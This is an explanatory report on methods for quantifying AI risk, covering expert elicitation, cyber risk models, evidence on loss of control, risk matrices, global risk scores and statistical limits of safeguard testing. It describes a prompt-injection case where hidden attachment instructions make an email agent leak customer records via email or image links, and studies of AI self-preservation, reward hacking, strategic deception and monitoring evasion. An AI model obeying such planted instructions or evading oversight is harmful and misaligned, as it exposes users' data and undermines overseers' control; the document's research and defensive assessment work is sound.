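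| 5 | Several risk curves | A separate curve for each expert or set of assumptions |

A developer who reports only the 0.0005 is working at level 3. Suppose that ten experts all gave that figure, or that nine said 0.00005 and the tenth said 0.00455. The average is the same in both cases, and only a level 5 analysis would show the split in the second. An assessor who sees that split ought to find out what the tenth expert knows.

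Higher levels take more work, and not every decision needs them. If the worst case at level 1 is tolerable, the assessor can stop there, but for advanced AI it seldom is. Touzet and colleagues point out that most of the uncertainty about advanced AI comes from incomplete knowledge, partly because outside researchers lack access to the systems. More research could reduce that uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about whether a particular attacker will be lucky.

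### SaferAI's cyber risk models

Murray and colleagues applied these methods to nine scenarios, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year.

They split the probability of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of hackers' techniques, and assumed that an attack fails if any step fails. The probability of the whole attack is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the step before it succeeded:

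P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to bring AI into the estimate. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench is based on 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. They then asked experts to estimate each uncertain quantity in the scenario, assuming attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. The answers form a table that converts a benchmark result into probabilities for each step, numbers of attackers and amounts of damage. When a new AI model comes out, an analyst can look up its result in the table without consulting the experts again.

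No data link success on a puzzle to success in a real attack, so the whole table is based on judgement. Producing it is also slow, because one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, with reasons, and then a second round. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios while role-playing as five different experts. One human expert then checked its figures for implausible values.

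Both the expert panel and the language model estimated the ransomware scenario, so their results can be compared directly. The model's probability estimates differed from the experts' by less than 6% on average and by at most 15%. Its estimates of quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences accumulated, and the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's. The model also sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI system that could solve harder tasks, which is inconsistent with the rules of the exercise. The experts made mistakes too. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower than it for a quantity that AI was supposed to increase.

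Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first was the best available in October 2025, when the leading systems solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was a system that solves both benchmarks completely. Their main results were:

- at the October 2025 level, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in email fraud by amateurs;
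- for a system that solves both benchmarks, the estimates were considerably higher again;
- no single factor explained the increase, since attackers gained in both the number and the quality of attacks;
- in almost every scenario, the uncertainty grew with the AI system's capability.

The email fraud result needs caution, because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. Estimated risk fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, and those falls also look doubtful. One explanation in the language model's output was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and cutting off the high end of a range lowers the average. At least part of the fall therefore comes from this change in the ranges.

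Murray and colleagues leave out the developer's safeguards. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, reasoning that determined people can currently get around most protections. In the programming assistant example, their estimates correspond to 1 attack a year, not 0.0005. To judge safeguards, an assessor would have to include the probability that an attacker gets past them as a further factor. The models also leave out improvements in the targets' defences, which would lower the estimates.

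Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as which kinds of attack AI helps most. Even these comparisons depend on the language model's errors being similar across scenarios, and they could check those errors in only one scenario.

### Loss of control

There is a long record of cybercrime but none of permanent loss of control over an AI system. Researchers have tried to address this gap by grading the quality of the evidence and by checking whether behaviour in small tests predicts behaviour in longer simulations.

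In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) took the first approach. They identified eight properties that theorists associate with loss of control and chose 19 studies that had tested AI systems for them. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. The ratings were "reasonable", "caution" and "insufficient", and a majority vote settled disagreements.

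Fixed rules turned the ratings into a judgement. A study with any insufficient rating counted as speculative. Mostly caution ratings made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on which way the findings pointed, and mostly reasonable ratings made it highly plausible or highly implausible. Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property and checked how the result would change with stricter or more generous raters:

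| Property | Studies | Judgement | Range, from strict to generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself to other computers) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
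| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring used for training) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
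| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", which means that there is evidence for the risk but it has serious weaknesses, not that the risk is improbable. No study received a reasonable rating for whether its results would hold in real use. Better evidence about the most dangerous properties may be unobtainable, since a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape, for example, would be irresponsible.

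The grading probably over-represents striking positive findings, because Uuk and colleagues favoured influential studies, and all the evidence concerns systems released up to mid-2025. They decline to combine the eight judgements into a probability because nobody has established how the properties work together.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, do combine such properties. They gave 13 AI models 29 short tasks covering three factors, each scored from 0 to 1: misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E). The overall score is the product:

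Loss-of-control score = M × C × E

A model with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 would get a combined score of 0.096. Multiplying the scores reflects the idea that loss of control requires all three factors, so a model with no tendency to evade monitoring gets zero however capable it is.

To test the score, Huang and colleagues built 20 longer scenarios in closed environments, each with 20 variations, making 400 cases. A model failed a case if it carried out the harmful objective and a second AI model, reviewing the record afterwards, did not notice. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Across individual pairs of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

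These results are encouraging for a method that needs only short tests, but 13 models are a small sample. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.84 would run from about 0.54 to 0.95. They aren't fully independent, because five belong to the Qwen family.

Part of the correlation may also come from the study's design. Huang and colleagues built each scenario by combining one aspect from each of the three factors, for example self-preservation with cyber capability and deception, and predicted failures from the model's scores on those same aspects. The study shows that short tests of a behaviour predict the same behaviour in a longer simulation, but it can't show that the three factors are the right ones for a real loss of control. A stronger test would use scenarios written by people who had not seen the framework, and models released after the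 researchers had finalised the score.

The two papers also seem to disagree about situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues judge it weakly implausible, while Huang and colleagues report an average score of 0.71 and describe the ability as well established in leading models. Newer models may be better at recognising their situation. The tests also differ, and Uuk and colleagues warn that many of them can't distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text. An assessor would need to run both kinds of test on the same models to find out why the results differ.

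Neither method produces a probability per year. The grading helps an assessor decide whether a scenario deserves further work and what evidence is missing. The behavioural score helps an assessor compare models and check whether a change has made one safer. Huang and colleagues, for example, reduced one model's average failure rate from 32% to 25% by training it against the motives on which it had scored worst. But the score is calculated by multiplying test results and is not calibrated to any real-world frequency, so a score of 0.17, about the highest in the study, does not mean a 17% chance of losing control.

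### The dispute over false precision

Critics object that numbers like these make guesses look more reliable than they are. Uuk and colleagues chose to grade evidence partly because exact probabilities for loss of control would be hard to justify. The cyber study also gives the objection some support, because in the one scenario where people and a language model estimated the same risk, their answers could differ more than tenfold. A figure with two or three significant digits would therefore be meaningless.

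Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts see where they disagree and correct the estimates together. Two experts may both call a risk "low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000, and never discover the difference. In their own study, for example, Murray and colleagues could trace surprising falls in risk to particular ranges that the language model had given, because every estimate was on record. If the model's estimates had been only phrases such as "slightly lower", nobody could have found the cause.

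Verbal grades also require judgement. Uuk and colleagues found that stricter raters would move five of the six "weakly plausible" properties down to "speculative". They could discover this only because they had published their grading rules, so the case for explicit assumptions applies to verbal grades as much as to numbers.

Still, this reply works well for frequent harms and much less well for the rarest and most severe ones, because an audit can correct an estimate only if there is evidence to check it against. For common attacks such as email fraud, reviewers will eventually learn from new incidents whether an estimate was too high or too low. For loss of control, that feedback may not arrive until it is too late, and reviewers can do little more than compare one judgement with another.

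A reasonable compromise is to make the figures only as precise as the evidence allows. The UK's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues give as an example, places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks in broad bands of likelihood and impact. Ranges also avoid false precision, and they can still settle some questions. In the Monte Carlo example, the 90% range ran from 0.00006 to 0.0045 serious attacks a year. If the risk threshold were 1 attack in 100 years, the whole range would be below it and the exact figure would not matter. But a threshold of 1 in 1,000 years would fall inside the range, so the assessor could not say whether the system met it.

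## Scoring risk for one system or for the whole world

The estimate of 0.0005 serious attacks a year applies to one company's programming assistant. It is a local risk score, which covers a single scenario, system or organisation. A global risk score covers the total risk to everyone across all scenarios, developers and deployments. The public faces this total risk, but most scores that assessors receive are local.

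The literature has no settled terms for this distinction. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "overall" risk to mean all the risks of one system together, which would still be a local score. Wisakanto and colleagues assess risks to society, but they too consider one system at a time. When a developer reports that "the risk" is low, the assessor needs to ask which systems and which people the figure includes.

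### What existing scores cover

Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate a software flaw from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage this would do to the affected system. It doesn't account for how many computers run the software, so a flaw gets the same base score whether the program has 50 users or 50 million.

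Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, score something larger, one deployment of an AI agent. In their example, a developer runs an online booking business alone and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to answer customers' emails and query the customer database. A malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions in an attachment, and the agent follows them and sends out other customers' records. The assessor scores this scenario in five steps:

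1. Ask the owner how badly the leak would hurt the business, and rate the impact as low, moderate or high.
2. List the routes to each of the attacker's two objectives, which are to take control of the agent's behaviour and to get the data out. Rate each route's likelihood from the attacker's skill and the existing controls.
3. For each objective, keep the most likely route, because an attacker will choose the easiest.
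4. Take the lower of the two likelihoods, because the attacker has to achieve both objectives.
5. Look up the likelihood and the impact in a risk matrix.

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very high (9) |
| **Moderate** | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
| **Low** | Very low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |

With OpenClaw's default settings, the scenario scores 9. Running the agent's commands in an isolated environment without network access leaves the score at 9, because the agent can still send the data by email or put it in an image link that the developer's messaging app opens automatically. The score falls to 3 only when the developer also limits the addresses that the agent can write to and removes such links from its messages.

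This is useful to the developer, who might otherwise have stopped at the isolated environment. But the score measures harm to the business. Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact as high because of the regulatory implications of the leak, so the customers' loss counts only to the extent that it causes trouble for the developer. The score would also be the same if 100,000 other businesses ran the agent with the same settings.

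Wisakanto and colleagues count harm to outsiders, but their report card describes only one system. It combines the likelihood and severity bands for all of that system's scenarios. If ten companies released similar models, assessors would produce ten report cards but no estimate of the combined risk.

### How risk matrices mislead

A matrix like the one above is easy to use, but it can put risks in the wrong order. Louis Anthony Cox showed this in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), a mathematical critique of the method. Van hamme and colleagues attach no numbers to their levels, so suppose that a low likelihood is below 10% a year and a high one above 50%. Suppose also that a moderate impact is a loss of between $100,000 and $10 million, and a high impact is anything above that. Two invented risks would then score as follows:

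| Risk | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses the agent to shut down a supplier | 9% (low) | $100 million (high) | $9 million | Moderate (3) |
| The agent pays out refunds by mistake | 60% (high) | $200,000 (moderate) | $120,000 | High (6) |

The refunds get twice the score of the attack, although the attack has 75 times the expected loss. A developer working in order of score would fix the refunds first.

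The error arises because each level covers a wide range. A loss of $11 million and a loss of $11 billion would both count as high. Cox found that matrices do worst when rare risks are severe and frequent risks are mild, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many AI risks follow this pattern, since small mistakes by an AI agent are common and help from AI with a pathogen is rare.

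Narrower bands reduce the problem. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten and the assessor adds the band numbers for likelihood and severity. Two risks with the same score can still differ by a factor of almost 100, because one may be near the top of both its bands and the other near the bottom. A risk that scores one point higher than another may still be smaller, though by less than a factor of ten. A risk that scores two points higher is always larger. These guarantees hold only if the top severity band has an upper limit, which is hard to set for a catastrophe.

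Risk matrices are likely to remain in use. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high" as an example of an acceptable risk estimate. An assessor who receives such an estimate should ask what ranges of probability and impact the words represent.

### Scores that anyone can reproduce

Two assessors may also disagree about the ratings that go into a score. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) try to reduce this disagreement in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. Their method assesses one AI software project from the files in its public code repository. An assessor rates 15 security controls from 0 to 3, where 3 is the strongest. One control is whether the project fixes the exact versions of the other software it relies on. A program then applies fixed rules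 to these ratings to calculate how feasible each of 54 attack techniques would be, again from 0 to 3. The techniques come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

The researchers used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check the rules for every possible combination of ratings. They wanted to establish that:

- every score stays between 0 and 3;
- every technique always receives a score;
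- the program applies its rules in the intended order of priority;
- strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible.

All 302 checks passed. This gives deterministic assurance that the scoring program follows its rules, but it does not show that those rules reflect the real danger from the AI projects.

The program turns ratings into scores without error, but the rest of the study shows how much still depends on choices and judgement. A second assessor independently rated two of the projects and gave the same rating as the first in 18 of 30 cases. Nearly all the other ratings were one level apart, but for one project's vulnerability scanning, one assessor gave 0 and the other gave 2.

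The totals also depend on which scoring rules are chosen. The standard rules let some controls make up for others. When Huang and colleagues tried stricter rules that did not allow this, all five projects received the worst possible total, both before and after a set of simulated improvements. Under the standard rules, the same improvements lowered the totals by 7% to 18%, but every project still had at least one attack technique at the highest level of feasibility because the controls that would have blocked it were missing.

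The researchers also gave every attack the same impact rating, since public code does not show where people use it. A classifier for a student project and one for a hospital could therefore get the same score. The researchers state that their scores are not probabilities and call the total a heuristic summary. The total can help an auditor trace a result to a file or see whether a project has improved. To support a safety claim, someone would have to show that projects with better scores suffer fewer or milder attacks.

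### From one developer to ten

An accurate risk score for one system can still give the wrong impression of the total risk. Suppose ten developers offer programming assistants with identical safeguards, and each faces 100 attempts a year from a separate group of attackers. The expected number of serious attacks for one developer is 0.0005 a year, which looks tolerable, but for all ten it is 0.005, or an average of one every 200 years.

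Now suppose that one of the ten has no safeguards. On the earlier figures, its 100 attempts lead to one serious attack a year. Attackers may also notice and take their attempts there:

| Situation | Each developer with safeguards | The developer without safeguards | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten have safeguards | 0.0005 | – | 0.005 |
| One has none, and attackers stay where they are | 0.0005 | 1 | 1.0045 |
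| One has none, and all 1,000 attempts move to it | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the last row, the nine careful developers have perfect local scores because nobody attacks them any more. An assessor who looked only at those nine would conclude that the situation had improved, even though the total is almost ten times the total in the row above.

Not all real attackers would move to the other assistant, because some would not know about it and it might be less capable. But even if only a tenth of the attempts against the careful developers moved, that would add 90 attempts and almost double the total.

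### What a global score adds

Much of the harm from AI falls on people outside the company that built it, so a developer that scores only its own losses will leave that harm out. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who was vulnerable to 24 AI risks and who was responsible for dealing with them. For nearly all the risks, the experts rated users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered developers moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly through legal liability, damage to their reputation and regulation.

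Wide use also multiplies small risks. Suppose an agent destroys important data once in every 10 million tasks. A company that gives it 10,000 tasks a year can expect this to happen once in 1,000 years and may reasonably ignore it. If 100,000 companies use the agent in the same way, together they can expect 100 such losses a year.

Some failures also spread from one developer to another. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is 0.01 a year, whether or not the failures are connected. If they are independent, the chance that all ten happen in the same year is 1 in 10³⁰. If all ten developers rely on one component and fail whenever it does, the chance is 1 in 1,000, even though each developer's own risk score is the same as before.

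The total can also grow when developers judge each release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers use very different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. They warn that a moving baseline can let the total rise without anyone noticing. If each new release is 10% riskier than the one before, risk reaches about 2.6 times its original level after ten new releases.

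A stricter rule does not fully solve this. One principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. If the first assistant on the market led to 0.0005 attacks a year, nine equally safe competitors would all pass, and if each assistant had different attackers, the total would still be ten times as high.

Marginal risk gives strange results when another unsafe system is already available. Suppose two developers offer assistants without safeguards, and attackers use one or the other for all 1,000 attempts. Each developer can truthfully argue that removing its assistant would change nothing, because attackers would switch to the other one. Each therefore has a marginal risk of zero, even though the two assistants together account for ten serious attacks a year.

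Developers seldom calculate even the combined risk of a single system. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks mostly set out how to accept or reject each risk separately, and that rules for combining risks are often absent or only implied. It is unclear, for example, whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. Other industries have methods for combining risks, such as using weighted sums or allowing one risk to increase if others fall by at least as much. There has been little research on whether these methods would work for advanced AI. Calculating the total risk from all developers would require a further step.

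### Why the total is hard to calculate

One objection to a global score is that it combines different kinds of harm into a single number. Ziosi and colleagues list financial losses from cyberattacks, deaths from weapons, loss of public trust and violations of rights, and doubt that these have a common measure. To add them, someone has to decide how many dollars equal a death or a wrongful arrest. People who disagree about that will disagree about the total, even if they agree on how much of each harm to expect.

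An assessor could instead report a separate total for each type of harm, such as expected deaths, financial losses and rights violations, and leave the trade-offs to whoever makes the decision. This makes the value judgements visible, but the assessor still has to avoid counting one incident as two when it belongs in more than one total. A cyberattack on a hospital, for example, may belong in both the deaths and the financial losses.

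Another objection is that no developer controls the total, since none can fix a competitor's assistant. In the example with one unsafe competitor, a careful developer that halved its own risk would reduce the total from 1.0045 to 1.00425 attacks a year. Judged by the total alone, its work would seem almost worthless. Local scores show a company what to repair better than the total does, as in the OpenClaw example. A regulator or another body that can see the whole industry would have to calculate the total, and whoever sets the risk threshold would have to decide how to divide it among developers.

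Estimates from different developers also do not add cleanly. Matrix scores cannot be added at all, since two moderate risks with 3 points each do not make one high risk with 6. Expected numbers of attacks can be added, but only if nobody counts the same attack twice. The total of 0.005 a year assumed ten separate groups of attackers. Suppose instead that the same 100 attackers try all ten assistants, and that each carries out at most one attack:

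- If success against one assistant has no bearing on success against the next, the total is still about 0.005.
- If the safeguards are so alike that whoever fails against one fails against all, the other nine assistants give attackers nothing new, and the total is 0.0005.

The local scores are identical in the two cases, but the totals differ tenfold. An assessor would need to know how much the attackers overlap and whether the same tricks work on every assistant. Perhaps only the developers have this information, and they have commercial reasons to keep it private.

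These objections are stronger against a precise total than against a rough one. The developer without safeguards adds about one attack a year, so it is by far the largest source of risk whether the others add 0.005 or 0.0005. A rough total for one type of harm can therefore show where most of the risk comes from, which separate local reports would not.

### Asking 272 experts about the whole world

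Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts to estimate risk on a global scale. They asked about harm from AI in general, rather than from a particular developer or system, over the five years to late 2030. The Delphi study had three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

The 24 risks come from a review that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They fall into seven areas:

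| Area | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unfair discrimination |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Loss of privacy |
| Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information |
| Malicious use | 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| Human–computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 6 | Concentration of power |
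| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Dangerous capabilities |

Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

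They did this for two futures. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The average probabilities of a catastrophe included:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
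| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10% and none fell below 5%. Three of the five are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

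These figures are very high, but they can't be added up into a global score because several risks overlap. If a criminal used AI to design a biological weapon, for instance, the event could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it is that at least one catastrophe will happen, and this can't be calculated from the answers they collected. With pragmatic mitigations, the probability could be as low as 12% if the catastrophes all happened together, or over 80% if the 24 risks were independent.

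There are also reasons to doubt the separate figures. Some of the experts volunteered for the survey, and volunteers may be more worried about AI risk than others in the field. The experts also rated the risks they specialised in, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. The researchers describe the results as a summary of what experts believe and do not claim that the results match real frequencies.

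The definition of a catastrophe also makes the scores hard to interpret, because one expert may have been thinking of a $100 billion loss and another of a million deaths, and both would have put their points in the same category. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. An average of 12% could therefore mean a serious chance of either a large financial loss or mass death.

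The ranking is more useful than the percentages, because a general tendency to overestimate would affect many of the estimates similarly. But the ranking of close results depends on wording and on who answered. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks under business as usual is 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the averages for dangerous capabilities, concentration of power and competition.

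An assessor also cannot divide these worldwide figures among developers to find out how much risk one new assistant would add. The figures do not show which safeguards are worth having, either. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described pragmatic mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies, and the survey did not ask which measures would work. The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities reflects how much the experts expect unspecified, untested measures to help.

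## How much tests can prove about probabilistic safeguards

The experts in that survey could only guess how well safeguards would work, and the failure rates in the programming assistant example were also guesses. A developer can replace these guesses with test results, but how much the results prove depends on the number of trials, who runs them, and whether the developer tests the safeguards together or separately.

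### Why these safeguards sometimes fail

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it examples of requests to decline and adjusting it until it declines them. This gives the model a tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule, and the tendency may not extend to a request unlike any of the examples. Most services also choose the words of an answer partly at random, so a model may refuse a request seven times and answer it the eighth. For this reason, Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, sent each harmful request to a model eight times and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once.

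A classifier gives each message a score for how harmful it looks and blocks messages above a cut-off. An input classifier reads the request, and an output classifier also reads the answer. A lower cut-off catches more harmful messages but blocks more harmless ones. Karne set every classifier to flag 1% of harmless requests. On a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, that setting would block 100,000 of them, so a company has a commercial reason to raise the cut-off, which lets more harmful messages through.

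Account-level checks track what a person does over time. The company may verify identities when people sign up, suspend users who keep making suspicious requests, and ban those who continue. These checks fail when a banned user returns or when a user never looks suspicious. Since the alerts usually come from the classifier, an attacker whose requests it misses may escape the account checks too.

### From an attacker's effort to a risk estimate

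A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an invented developer with a public AI assistant. They measure how much time the safeguards cost an attacker, instead of what percentage of requests they block. The developer proceeds as follows:

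1. Specify the attacker. The example concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way.
2. Have specialists write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need the assistant to answer.
3. Pay a red team, people who attack a system in order to test it, to get answers to those requests. Record how many each member obtains and how long it takes.
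4. Add time for account bans. Real bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer only tells members when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their time. A second red team finds out how large the penalty should be.
5. Estimate how far the delay would set attackers back, and how many would give up before succeeding.
6. Convert this into expected harm per year, and subtract the harm that novices would cause if the assistant did not exist.
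7. Compare the difference with the risk threshold, and release the assistant only if the estimate is lower.

The conversion in steps 5 and 6 uses this formula:

Expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt. The function *f(t)* describes how long attackers keep trying, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. Safeguards change only *p(t)*. If they add 60 days to work that would otherwise take 30, an attacker who spends 90 days has the same chance of success as one who spends 30 days without safeguards.

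These figures are invented. There are 100 attempts a year, 80 of the attackers give up after 30 days and 20 after 90 days, and the safeguards triple the time everything takes.

| Situation | Chance of success within 30 days | Chance of success within 90 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.028 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.5% | 3% | 1 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.14 |

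With safeguards, the assistant adds 0.112 successes a year, or about one every nine years. Without them, it would add almost one a year. If the threshold were one every 20 years, the developer could not release the assistant, even though its safeguards remove almost 90% of the added risk.

A weak red team would make the estimate unreliable. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to hire people who are skilled at evading safeguards, pay them well for succeeding, and give them at least the resources that real attackers have. Members should not own shares in the company, because they would profit from finding nothing. They may attempt the requests in any order, so they can start with the easiest. Real attackers have less choice, so this should make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

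Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the formula's assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. For example, the formula assumes that attempts do not affect each other, but someone may publish a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for almost any request, and every other attacker could then use it.

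In a simulation of that event with invented values, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold. The developer in the example has promised to correct such problems within one month, so it would have time to act. The argument therefore relies on a reactive safeguard. The argument does not work for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave for future research.

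The final claim also depends on many separate claims, such as that the requests are representative and that the red team is more skilled than the novices. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a seven-part fragment of another safety case, about cyber misuse. They found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part. If an assessor were 95% confident in each part, confidence in the whole would be about 70%. The calculation treats the seven parts as independent and assumes that all must hold. Confidence might be higher if several separate arguments supported the same claim.

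### What a run without failures shows

The simplest evidence for a low failure rate is a series of trials in which the safeguards never fail. Assume that every trial has the same probability of failure, *p*, and that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a run this good would happen only 5% of the time:

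(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 3,000 trials with no failure, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Claiming a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/*n*.

One failure in n trials raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. A developer that sees 2 failures in 2,000 trials has measured a failure rate of 0.1%, but can only claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%.

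Good safeguards can also fail a strict test. If the true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, the chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure is only 22%. A developer that wants to pass reliably needs a test with more trials that allows a few failures.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a requirement that aircraft software fail in no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, on average, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still need 114 years.

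In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no earlier opinion about a program should conclude from a period without failures. If the program has run for a time *t₀* without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will run another 1,000 without one. An assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe the program is that reliable before testing it, because the test adds very little support for that belief.

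AI safeguards do not always need such extreme reliability. Flight-control software may process ten inputs a second, so to meet its target it can fail on no more than about 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs. The programming assistant faces only 100 serious attempts a year. Butler and Finelli recognised that testers can establish very high reliability for a system that acts rarely but can be tested quickly.

A serious attempt at misuse is slow to reproduce. The table below assumes 100 such attempts on the assistant a year, a 1% chance that an attacker who gets help will succeed, and two weeks of a tester's time per trial.

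| Tolerable frequency of serious attacks | Highest acceptable failure rate of the safeguards | Trials needed, with no failures | Testers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 years | 10% | 30 | 1.2 years |
| 1 in 100 years | 1% | 300 | 12 years |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.1% | 3,000 | 115 years |
| 1 in 1 million years | 0.0001% | 3 million | 115,000 years |

A large company could run the tests in the first two rows by employing several testers at once. Those in the third row would be a major project, and those in the fourth are impossible.

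A computer can send 3 million prompts much faster than people can make 3 million attempts to defeat a safeguard, but the test would measure the failure rate only for those prompts. A person making a single attempt may spend weeks looking for a weakness and try something unlike any of them.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that when automation makes it easy to run many tests, other doubts become more important. One is whether testers can trust the method used to judge each result. In tests of AI safeguards, the judge is often another AI model. If it recognises only 80% of harmful answers, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers after 3,000 trials with none detected rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. If it never recognises a certain kind of harmful answer, more trials will not reveal the problem.

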